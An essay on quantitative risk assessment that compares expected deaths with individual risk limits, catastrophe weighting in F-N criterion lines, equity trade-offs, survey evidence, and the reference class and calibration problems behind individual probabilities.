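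Limits on individual risk are still useful. A job that gives one worker a 1 in 2 chance of death adds only 0.5 expected deaths to the national total, so a regulator who looked only at totals might leave that worker unprotected. Rheinberger and Treich describe individual limits as a way to distribute risk more equitably.

HSE combines an individual limit with a population test when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant developments where a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these levels, it also considers how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. Adler's argument gives good reason to add a population test to an individual limit, but little reason to abolish the limit.

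### Saving more lives with the same money

According to Hansson, all the major kinds of technological risk analysis share one model, which he calls "objectivist expected utility". The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by a measure of how bad it is, then adds the results. The probabilities are objectivist because the analyst treats them as real frequencies or tendencies, not just degrees of belief. The measure of badness is objectivist because it is proportional to something countable, such as deaths.

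The usual argument for this model is that it works in the long run. In Hansson's example, a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Road accidents are so numerous that chance variations largely cancel out. If the calculations are correct, a government that makes belts compulsory can be confident that about 100 fewer people will die each year.

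A related argument concerns consistency between programmes. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) describes the view of economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi that society's management of risk is deeply flawed. They think officials overreact to unlikely but striking dangers, such as chemical disasters, and do too little about smoking, diet and cars. They propose judging programmes by the number of lives saved.

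Suppose an agency spends $50 million on a programme that prevents one death for every $1 million, and $50 million on another that prevents one death for every $10 million. Together they prevent 55 deaths. If the cheaper programme could expand at the same cost per death prevented, the whole budget would prevent 100. The agency can only discover that it could prevent 45 more deaths if it counts deaths across the two groups on one scale. It does not need to put a price on a life, because the budget is the same in both cases.

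The comparison depends on the estimates of deaths prevented, which may be poor. If one programme controls a carcinogen and the models of its effects at low doses differ by a factor of 10,000, switching models could reverse the ranking, even if the estimates for road safety are reliable.

Linnerooth-Buyer's objection is more basic. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people want for themselves, so a rule of saving the most lives fits it only if people mainly want to maximise their chances of survival. People may also reasonably care about how a risk arises and whether they control it, though Zeckhauser and Viscusi tend to attribute behaviour that doesn't maximise survival to the limits of human rationality. On her view, an agency that prevents 55 deaths instead of 100 has not necessarily made a mistake, but it would need to explain what the public got in exchange for the other 45 lives.

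Hansson also doubts that the long-run argument holds for rare events. Suppose an official must choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of one that kills a single person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1. If this is the only decision of its kind, the option with fewer expected deaths is not guaranteed to result in fewer actual deaths.

The official could treat the choice as one of many and follow the same rule for all of them, so that good and bad luck tend to cancel. Hansson accepts this for cases like vehicle safety, where regulators make many similar decisions. But he points out that the result may depend on how officials group their decisions. Protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority when it is grouped with other radiation hazards than when it is grouped with other workplace hazards. Some events, such as a nuclear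 war, are too large to cancel out even if every decision in the world follows the rule.

Hansson adds a case in which the rule seems unfair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if they send him in and 10 if they release the gas, so the rule requires them to send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

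These objections count against always minimising expected deaths, but they are much weaker against using expected deaths as a measurement. The factory managers, for instance, need both figures to know how many lives they would be risking to spare the repairman. For a single rare event, 0.05 is still the average over the possible outcomes, but nobody should expect it to match what happens.

### One disaster or many single deaths

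Linnerooth-Buyer compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people. In each case, everyone has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is one. The likely death tolls are very different, as a calculation from her figures shows:

| What may happen | Chance that nobody dies | Chance of 10 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately faces a 1 in 1,000 risk | 37% | About 1 in 9 million |
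| There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk | 90% | About 5% |
| There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies | 99.9% | 0.1% |

She illustrates the middle row with an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser. Doctors want to give 1,000 patients a drug that is 90% likely to be perfectly safe and 10% likely to give each patient a 1 in 100 risk of cancer. One patient's cancer doesn't cause another's, but the patients' outcomes are linked because the doctors don't know which kind of drug it is. The chance of many deaths therefore depends partly on how much the doctors know. A trial that settled the question would remove the link, and the expected deaths would become either zero or 10.

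Economists who hold that people care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer one row to another. Each person benefits equally whichever risk is removed, so each should be willing to pay the same amount to remove any of them. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, also treats the rows equally.

The lawyer Cass Sunstein disagrees, as Rheinberger and Treich report. He compares a one in a million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but he would deal with the threat to 200 million first. He argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

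An assessor can agree with Sunstein and still count every death equally. The survivors of such a disaster might have no working hospitals, food supply or government. Adding those losses to the deaths would raise the total harm without giving any death more weight.

Two examples in Rheinberger and Treich's paper suggest that these further effects can point either way. The US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together. If one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, flying separately guarantees that one member dies and three are bereaved. If the family flies together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, leaving none of them to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one in either case, and the reasons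 for preferring one arrangement concern the people who survive.

Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to having one event decide everybody's fate. Some critics find it morally objectionable to give deaths extra weight because there are many of them, since this seems to imply that a life is worth more if others are lost with it. Wanting some control over one's own fate may be easier to defend, although economists often call it irrational.

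### Official limits on large accidents

Some regulators limit the frequency of large accidents directly. HSE proposes to treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The limit comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where many people lived near industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE applied this political judgement about one place to similar hazards, but warns that the limit may not be valid for other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

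HSE is also cautious about adding such risks together. It says assessors may then have to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or allow for the dread of cancer, and that there are no generally agreed weights for doing so.

The Dutch guide value for industrial sites covers accidents of different sizes with one formula. The frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should not exceed 0.001 ÷ N² a year:

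| Deaths (N) | Highest frequency per year | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of 2 (ignoring the minus sign). Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that if the slope were 1, the frequency multiplied by the deaths would be the same at every point on the line. Rheinberger and Treich read a slope above 1 as a sign that the regulator is averse to catastrophes.

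At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit. The comparison is rough, because HSE's figure is the most it would tolerate, while the Dutch figure is a guide. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the two countries did not derive their figures from a shared measure of how bad disasters are.

Adler reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals partly concern a different measure, the risk that a reactor accident will immediately kill an average person living near the plant. Because this is an average, it could be the same for a plant with 1,000 neighbours and a plant with 100,000. A regulator who relied on it alone would have the same problem Adler finds in the rules for toxic chemicals.

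### Why limit lines give inconsistent verdicts

To apply a limit line, a regulator draws a plant's F-N curve on the same graph and checks whether the curve rises above the line at any point. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that this test can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

The test depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. If C(n) is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, the regulator in effect calculates:

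intolerability = the largest value of F(n) ÷ C(n)

A plant passes if the result is 1 or less. Nothing else about the curve counts, which can produce odd results. Suppose the permitted frequency is 1 ÷ n a year (much too high for a real plant, but easy to work with). A plant whose curve follows this limit exactly from 1 death to 100 passes, with about 5.2 expected deaths a year. Another plant, whose only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.011 a year, has just 1.1 expected deaths a year but fails because the limit at 100 deaths is 0.01.

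The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same limit line. One system has an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another has an accident that kills 100, with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each system is exactly at its limit. To be consistent, the two together should also be exactly at their joint limit, which is the sum of the separate limits, or 2 ÷ n.

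| | Frequency | Limit | Frequency ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that kills 10, alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| System that kills 100, alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both systems, 10 or more deaths | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Both systems, 100 or more deaths | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The combined intolerability is 0.55, which looks comfortably safe even though neither system has changed. Assessing systems together can also allow plants to pass when they ought to fail. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each system would score 1.5 and be intolerable alone, but together they would score 0.825 and pass.

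This happens because the two curves come closest to their limits at different numbers of deaths, and the highest ratio for the pair is not the average of the separate ratios. Expected deaths avoid this problem because they can simply be added. Each system has one expected death a year, so the pair has two, and a joint limit of two would give the same result as separate limits of one.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which means average harm. A regulator who is averse to disasters can still follow this advice by giving larger accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich describe a common formula, in which the harm of an accident that kills d people is d raised to a power γ:

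expected disutility = the sum of (frequency × d^γ) over all accidents

If γ is 1, this is expected deaths. If γ is 2, an accident that kills 100 counts as much as 10,000 single deaths. In Evans and Høj's example, the two systems would then have disutilities of 10 and 100 a year, or 110 together, so the weighted figures can be added just as the unweighted ones can. Evans and Verlander have therefore found a fault in limit lines, but they haven't shown that caring more about disasters is inconsistent.

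An awkward consequence of giving extra weight to large accidents is that the value of protecting one person depends on how many other people die, even if the regulator can do nothing for them. With γ = 2, preventing one death in an accident that would otherwise kill 100 is worth 100² − 99², or 199, times as much as preventing the only death in an accident. Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars find this kind of dependence problematic.

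### Equal risks and the chance of the worst outcome

Fairness may conflict with the wish to avoid disasters. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that they do under precise definitions of each. An example with two people and one expected death illustrates his result.

If one person is certain to die and the other is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent risk of 0.5, there are three possible death tolls:

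chance of no deaths = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

chance of one death = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

chance of two deaths = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Most people would probably find equal risks fairer, but equalizing the risks creates a 1 in 4 chance that both people die, which was impossible before. Smaller steps towards equality also raise this chance. If the risks are 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, the chance that both die is 0.25 − x², which rises as x shrinks.

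Keeney's conclusion concerns the value that a decision-maker gives to each death toll. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths. Someone who prefers equal risks must hold that:

0.25 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(1) + 0.25 × u(2) > u(1)

This simplifies to u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2), so the first death must be a greater loss than the second. A person who is averse to catastrophes considers the second death the greater loss. Keeney also notes that the expected number of deaths does nothing to promote equity, since it is the same however the risks are shared.

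The proof assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard and colleagues say that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, where one event often threatens many people. Rheinberger and Treich use three cases, each decided by a coin toss, to separate the goals. With Ann and Ben as the two people:

| | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Nobody dies | Both die | 0.5 | 0.5 |
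| Random victim | Ben dies | Ann dies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed victim | Ben dies | Ben dies | 0 | 1 |

All three have one expected death. Someone who wants equal chances will reject the fixed victim, and someone who is averse to catastrophes will reject the shared fate. The random victim satisfies both, because Ann and Ben face equal risks from the coin toss but cannot both die. So the conflict can disappear if a regulator can choose how the deaths are linked. Regulators seldom can, and Bernard and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a similar conflict remains for linked risks.

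Equality can also refer to outcomes. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Choosing the victim at random is a fair process, but it leaves one person dead and the other alive. Only a shared fate guarantees that Ann and Ben end up equal, and it puts both their lives at risk. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, find that there is more room to respect both kinds of goal when the only possible outcomes are life and death than in choices generally.

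### What people choose when asked

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even if the small accidents did more harm overall. If this were true, steep limit lines might simply reflect what people want. Rheinberger and Treich checked the idea against surveys in which people made choices about other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three towards aversion and three are mixed. ("Accepting" means preferring the option with the more spread-out death toll when the expected deaths are the same.)

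Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

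The wording of a question can change which risk people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly leave 400 dead. The other had a 1 in 3 chance that nobody would die and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the question gave the number saved, but by only 22% when it gave the number of deaths. When Druckman later gave both numbers, 43% chose it.

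Some answers that look like acceptance of catastrophes may instead reflect a concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal shares would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. The alternative was to give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. The expected number of deaths was 10 either way, and all but one person chose equal shares.

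Equal shares do make the death toll more variable, as Keeney's result predicts, but only slightly. The variance (a measure of spread) is 9 with equal shares and 8.75 without, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference attracted anyone. When Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, people's answers matched their preferences almost perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that people are averse to risking multiple deaths. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with an independent risk for every member, which carried about a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

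The type of hazard may explain some of the differences. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents, while Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. He estimated γ at 0.84 for road deaths, meaning people treated an accident that kills 100 as about as bad as 48 single deaths. Officials may also think differently from the public. A study of 22 senior French administrators found strong aversion, but Swedish officials were split. About 40% preferred to avoid large accidents, about 40% preferred to avoid small ones, and the rest were indifferent.

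Rheinberger and Treich are cautious about all these results. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and few people are used to making decisions for a whole society. Some respondents may also have struggled to grasp the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, in which case their answers reflect the limits of imagination as well as their values. The surveys undermine the claim that the public clearly wants disasters to be given extra weight, but they are weak evidence about threats to millions of people and cannot show how much weight a regulator ought to give disasters.

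### More than one coherent total

After accepting a set of probabilities, someone can still choose between expected deaths and a total that gives disasters more or less weight. A regulator may also limit individual risk, whichever total it uses. These choices depend on values, so supporters of expected deaths cannot claim that rationality alone requires their measure.

The totals need not be arbitrary, and people who prefer different ones may still have something to compare. Suppose a town must choose between two plants. One has accidents that kill one person each, at a rate of 0.2 a year. The other has an accident that kills 100 people, at a rate of 0.001 a year. The expected deaths per year are 0.2 and 0.1, so a neutral resident will choose the plant with the large accident. A resident who gives disasters extra weight, by raising the number of deaths in each accident to a power γ, will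 compare 0.2 with 0.001 × 100^γ. These are equal when γ is about 1.15.

Residents with a γ below 1.15 should therefore accept the plant with the large accident, and those with a γ above 1.15 should prefer the plant with the single deaths. They can agree on every frequency and death toll and know which value judgement divides them. The regulator should publish the frequencies and death tolls as well as a final score, because residents could not identify their disagreement or apply their own weights from the score alone.

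## The view that the total is firmer than the individual figure

Several statisticians and philosophers give reasons to think that we can say what a million people's risks add up to even if nobody can say what one person's risk is. Suppose an assessor gives someone a 1% chance of dying this year. Whether the person dies or survives, the outcome won't show that the figure was wrong. But if the assessor gives the same figure to a million unconnected people and 50,000 of them die, the forecast was clearly too low.

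*P. Dawid, On Individual Risk* (The Reasoner, 2016) illustrates the difference with the mathematician George Pólya's example of rain falling on two identical paving stones. We can predict that both stones will end up wet, but not which one the next drop will hit. Adams's account of insurers is similar, since they need only the average risk.

### Sam's risk of dying

Dawid asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, or only among those who also match him on smoking, drinking, diet or exercise. Suppose the records show the following:

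| Traits that match Sam's | People in the records | Deaths within a year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Age, sex and smoking | 15,000 | 300 | 2% |
| Age, sex, smoking and exercise | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% |
| All of these, plus diet, job and family history | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Every rate in the table is correct for its group, but the records do not show which rate is Sam's risk. This is the reference class problem. If the insurer uses only a few traits, it ignores things it knows about Sam, but if it uses all of them, it has no one left to compare him with.

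Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle at some value as the insurer adds more traits, and little evidence that it does. If it did settle, that value might be Sam's real risk, which Dawid calls "deep" risk. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict the result, and the probability would then be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody means to include information that deep, but finds no clear rule for where to stop. In *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities*, Dekkers and Mulder (2020) argue that attempts to predict perfectly who will get a disease will fail, partly because they assume that individual risks of this kind exist.

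The problem affects real decisions. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that she had chosen a preventive double mastectomy after her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The US National Cancer Institute later put the risk for women with her mutation at 55–65%.

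In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) says the doctors could call 87% their patient's own risk, as long as they accepted that it depended on their model, as every probability does. He doesn't regard the reference class as a real problem, because an assessor can choose whichever method gives accurate totals for the groups that matter. This is a reasonable answer for a regulator, who cares about such groups, but it is less helpful to a patient making a decision about her own body.

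### From group to individual

Dawid considers two ways to connect individual risks with group frequencies. One is to start with the frequency in a group and apply it to a member. A frequentist, who defines probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, can do this only if the members are identical in every relevant respect, which Sam and the other men in the records are not.

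Someone who treats probability as personal belief needs only a weaker condition, called exchangeability. An assessor's beliefs about a group are exchangeable if shuffling the members' names would leave those beliefs unchanged. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such an assessor must expect the frequency to settle at some value in the long run. An assessor who learns that value should use it as the probability for each member.

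For example, suppose an examiner knows nothing that distinguishes the students in a large group from one another, and learns that 20% of them will fail. The examiner should then give each student, including Karl, a 20% chance of failing. If the examiner discovers that Karl is unusually bright, 20% is no longer the right figure for him, but it's still the right figure for the group, because new information about one student barely affects the total.

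There may also be more than one group to choose from. Suppose Karl fails 5% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail statistics. Dawid points out that an assessor could justify either rate as Karl's risk of failing statistics, depending on which records they have seen. An assessor who has seen both should use both, but it is far from obvious how to combine them.

### From individual to group

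Dawid's other approach starts with an assessor who has already given each person a probability, and asks how those probabilities should relate to what happens. The simplest requirement is overall calibration, which means that over a long series of cases the average forecast should approach the proportion of events that occur:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n ≈ number of deaths ÷ n

The left side is expected deaths divided by the number of people, so the test compares the expected total with the actual one.

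An assessor who assigns probabilities to individuals must also accept what those probabilities imply about the total. Suppose an assessor gives each of n people an independent 1% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.01n, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically is from the expected one, is √(n × 0.01 × 0.99).

| People | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected deaths |
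|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |

As the group grows, the assessor becomes nearly certain that the total will be close to the forecast in percentage terms. Dawid's general result is that an assessor must assign probability 1 to overall calibration in the long run. If calibration fails, an event the assessor had ruled out has happened, which discredits the whole set of forecasts. The test compares forecasts with deaths, not with "true" individual risks, so it works even if, as Dawid believes, no such risks exist.

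The result applies if the cases are independent, or if the assessor makes each forecast after seeing the earlier outcomes. The million people below one dam in the earlier example meet neither condition. Their outcomes all depend on a single event, so they test the assessor's forecasts no better than one resident's outcome would.

Overall calibration is also a weak test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day, but only this second forecaster predicts which days will be rainy.

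Dawid therefore considers stricter tests. A critic might check whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. The forecaster who always says 50% would still pass this kind of test, because it rains on half the days, but would fail if the critic checked only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. In the strictest version, the critic may select days using anything the forecaster knew at the time, for example by choosing every Tuesday that followed two wet days.

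### Forecasts that must converge

Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this strictest kind, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the series continues. The forecasters therefore eventually almost agree about individuals, even though the tests are applied only to groups.

Suppose forecasters are estimating how likely prisoners are to commit another violent crime, and all they know about each prisoner is a score that puts them in one of nine categories. A forecaster must then give everyone in a category that category's actual reoffending rate. Two forecasters could disagree about the rate at first, but one who kept using the wrong rate would eventually fail.

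But the result doesn't give Sam a definite risk. It concerns an endless series, so a forecaster could change the figures for Sam and a thousand other people and still pass. The figures also depend on the forecaster's information. A forecaster who knows the wind speed will give different chances of rain from one who doesn't, and both may pass the tests for their own information. On the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better informed one's forecasts will vary, but their average will approach 40%.

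Another difficulty is that forecasts that pass every test typically can't be computed. They exist, but no procedure is guaranteed to find them for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid suggests that an assessor may do better to deliberately use only a few characteristics. The forecasts will be less specific to each person but more likely to be accurate for groups.

### Agreement on the total alone

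Clara and Hugo assess the risk from a contaminated water supply used by 1,000 people. Clara assigns everyone a 1% risk of death. Hugo believes that only the 100 people on one street are in danger, and assigns each of them a 10% risk and everyone else zero.

| | Expected deaths on the street | Expected deaths elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 900 × 0.01 = 9 | 10 |
| Hugo | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 900 × 0 = 0 | 10 |

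Clara and Hugo both expect 10 deaths, although they disagree about each person's risk. If the risks are independent, they also nearly agree about how much the number of deaths may vary, with standard deviations of 3.1 for Clara and 3.0 for Hugo. Thirty deaths would discredit both estimates, but no plausible total would show which of them was right.

An official deciding whether to replace the water supply can use the figure of 10 without settling their dispute. The official would have to settle it if there were only enough bottled water for 100 people, because Clara thinks that giving the water to the street would prevent one death, while Hugo thinks it would prevent all ten.

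Evidence can bear on the disagreement. Suppose six people on the street die and four die elsewhere. The total is exactly what both assessors expected, but both were wrong. Hugo had ruled out the four deaths elsewhere. Clara's figures gave only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of six or more deaths on the street.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn this kind of comparison into a general procedure. If two models give substantially different probabilities to a large part of the population, their average forecasts must also differ for some large group. The assessors measure how often the event occurs in that group, which proves at least one model wrong. They correct that model so its average is right for the group, then look for another disagreement. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so the process soon ends with two models that nearly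 agree about nearly everyone.

This procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are right. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God has chosen the wet days at random in advance, so that each day's chance is 0% or 100%. No one could tell the two worlds apart from weather records. The procedure also needs data on large groups, and it may leave a few people on whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these cases more expert attention or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

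So assessors with enough data can settle much of their disagreement about individuals, but they need less data to check the total. One reason is that mistakes about different people can cancel out. Clara's figures were too low for the street and too high elsewhere, but her total was still right. Mistakes that push everyone's figure in the same direction don't cancel out. If both assessors had used a model that made the toxin look ten times safer than it was, their total would have been ten times too low, and their agreement would have been no evidence that the total was right.

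The total also depends on treating each death alike. Höltgen argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in a set will occur, and that this is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event. Clara and Hugo no longer agree on the total if it weights each death by the years of life lost. Suppose the people on the street are children who would each lose 70 years, and everyone else would lose 20. Clara then expects a loss of 1 × 70 + 9 × 20 = 250 years, and Hugo expects 10 × 70 = 700.

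### Adler's case for Bayesian risk

Adler argues that American safety rules neglect population size and use a frequentist idea of individual risk. He argues that regulators should instead use a Bayesian one, which treats probability as a degree of belief that the assessor revises as evidence arrives.

The choice between frequentist and Bayesian probability matters for the drug described earlier, which has a 10% chance of giving every patient a 1 in 100 risk of cancer. A frequentist would say that each patient's risk is either zero or 1 in 100, and nobody knows which. For 1,000 patients, the frequentist can say only that the expected number of cancers is either 0 or 10. A Bayesian would put each patient's risk at 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and so would expect one cancer among the 1,000 patients and could compare it with the drug's benefits.

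Adler argues that the Bayesian figure is the one that matters for cost-benefit analysis, and for any view that judges policies by their effects on people's welfare. He also finds frequentist individual risk a poor basis for regulation under views that prioritize safety, rights, fair agreement or democracy. But he doesn't want to abandon risk assessment, which he calls "a great leap forward for public rationality".

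A Bayesian total still depends on whose beliefs go into it. If another team of doctors thought the drug only 1% likely to be harmful, they would expect 0.1 cancers instead of one.

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, raises the related objection that, under the most permissive form of Bayesianism, two people with the same evidence may reach very different probabilities even if they hold consistent beliefs and update them by a fixed rule. A regulator could avoid the largest disagreements by requiring assessors to use the available data and by checking their past forecasts.

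A Bayesian must also decide which data to use. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller recommends treating patients' probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should shape the belief. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek holds that basically every interpretation of probability has its own reference class problem.

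Burri reports that in earlier work Adler accepted, for legal purposes, the practical answer of using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. She objects that this ignores factors that clearly matter but nobody has measured. The objection has less force against a total. Ignoring the street made no difference to Clara's ten expected deaths, but it would have if she had taken her 1% from a town where far fewer people lived on such streets.

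### Burri's dog walker

In many moral theories, whether someone may do something risky depends on the size of the risk it imposes on others. Burri thinks these theories should stop using such individual figures. In her main example, the owner of a pit bull called Faustus wants to know the chance that the dog will injure somebody on an hour's walk.

From national accident statistics and a guess at how long people walk their dogs, the owner calculates an average of 0.00000137 accidents an hour. But Faustus belongs to a breed that many people consider dangerous, and the owner lives in a crowded area. On the other hand, Faustus is good-natured and usually on a leash, and the owner has a lot of experience with dogs. Burri considers three things the owner could do:

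- Search for data on every factor, which could take a very long time and may fail.
- Guess the adjustments. In Burri's example, the owner multiplies by 10 for the breed and by 2 for the crowds, then divides by 5, 2 and 2 for the other factors. These happen to cancel exactly, so the owner ends up with 0.00000137 again. If the breed in fact raised the risk a thousandfold, the answer would be a hundred times too low.
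- Keep the national average, and accept that it isn't the risk of walking Faustus.

Burri concludes that a rule based on individual risk gives people little practical help. She thinks that even an ideally careful and well-informed reasoner would often refuse to name a figure for that risk. If right and wrong depended on the figure, there would often be no answer to whether someone may walk a dog, which Burri finds implausible. She distinguishes her problem from the reference class problem because the reasoner may know exactly which factors matter but lack data on their effects.

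One objection is that people often need only a rough limit. The philosopher James Lenman compares a country drive that gives local people a 1 in a million risk of death with a hobby of setting off explosions in a kitchen, which gives the neighbours a 1 in 10 risk. The explosions are clearly far more dangerous, even without precise figures. Burri accepts that rough limits sometimes work. For example, an experienced owner who keeps a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside can be confident that her risk is below average. But rough limits fail when some factors raise the risk and others lower it, as they do for Faustus. Burri expects such cases to be very common, though this is her judgement rather than a survey result.

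A medical article in Dutch, *Wat betekent een kans voor een individuele patiënt*, takes a more favourable view of individual figures. It argues that a patient's probability cannot be objectively true but need not be arbitrary, and it describes a good prediction as a rational estimate for a stated reference class. Burri could accept the dog owner's figure as an average for dog walkers, but she would deny that it measures the risk from this particular walk.

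Her own proposal relies on totals. Society should set rules for dog owners, such as when to use a leash, and use society-level data to check that the overall harm is low enough and that less restrictive rules wouldn't work about as well. People should generally follow these rules, except where a rule clearly serves no purpose or isn't enough. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip a basic training course, but a beginner shouldn't adopt an aggressive dog that could drag him off his feet, even if the rules allow it.

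Although expected deaths are the sum of individual risks, a regulator can estimate the total directly by counting accidents, without knowing how it divides among dog owners. The total is easier to estimate than the risk from Faustus, but it still requires judgement about what to count. In Burri's example, the accident statistics include bites at home and at the vet, and the number of hours walked is a guess.

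### Events that have never happened

All these arguments for the total rely on a large number of outcomes. Höltgen gives a formula for the maximum share of samples that would be misleading. If an assessor's forecasts are wrong by 0.2 on average across a whole population, at most about 10% of possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05. This maximum falls to 0.4% with 500 cases but rises to 89% with only 10.

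Rare accidents are harder still. The two engineers described earlier put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. If the plant runs for 50 years without an accident, that outcome was 99.5% likely on the cautious engineer's estimate and 99.995% likely on the optimistic engineer's. The record gives almost no reason to prefer either estimate, though one is a hundred times the other.

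Records from similar plants would help. If 400 of them ran for 50 years without an accident, the probability of that record would be 14% under the cautious engineer's figure and 98% under the optimist's. But someone would have to decide whether plants of different ages and designs were similar enough to count together, so the reference class problem would affect the total as well as the individual figures.

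Some events have no close precedent, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth or a global catastrophe caused by AI. An assessor may still have a good record of forecasting other things. Höltgen thinks that this gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to trust a single forecast, and Dawid would place limited confidence in a forecaster who has passed suitable tests. But success with weather or elections may be little evidence of skill at forecasting a kind of event that has never occurred. Höltgen says it is too much to hope for calibration across a few very serious decisions, and suggests that people may have reason to be more averse to risk in such cases.

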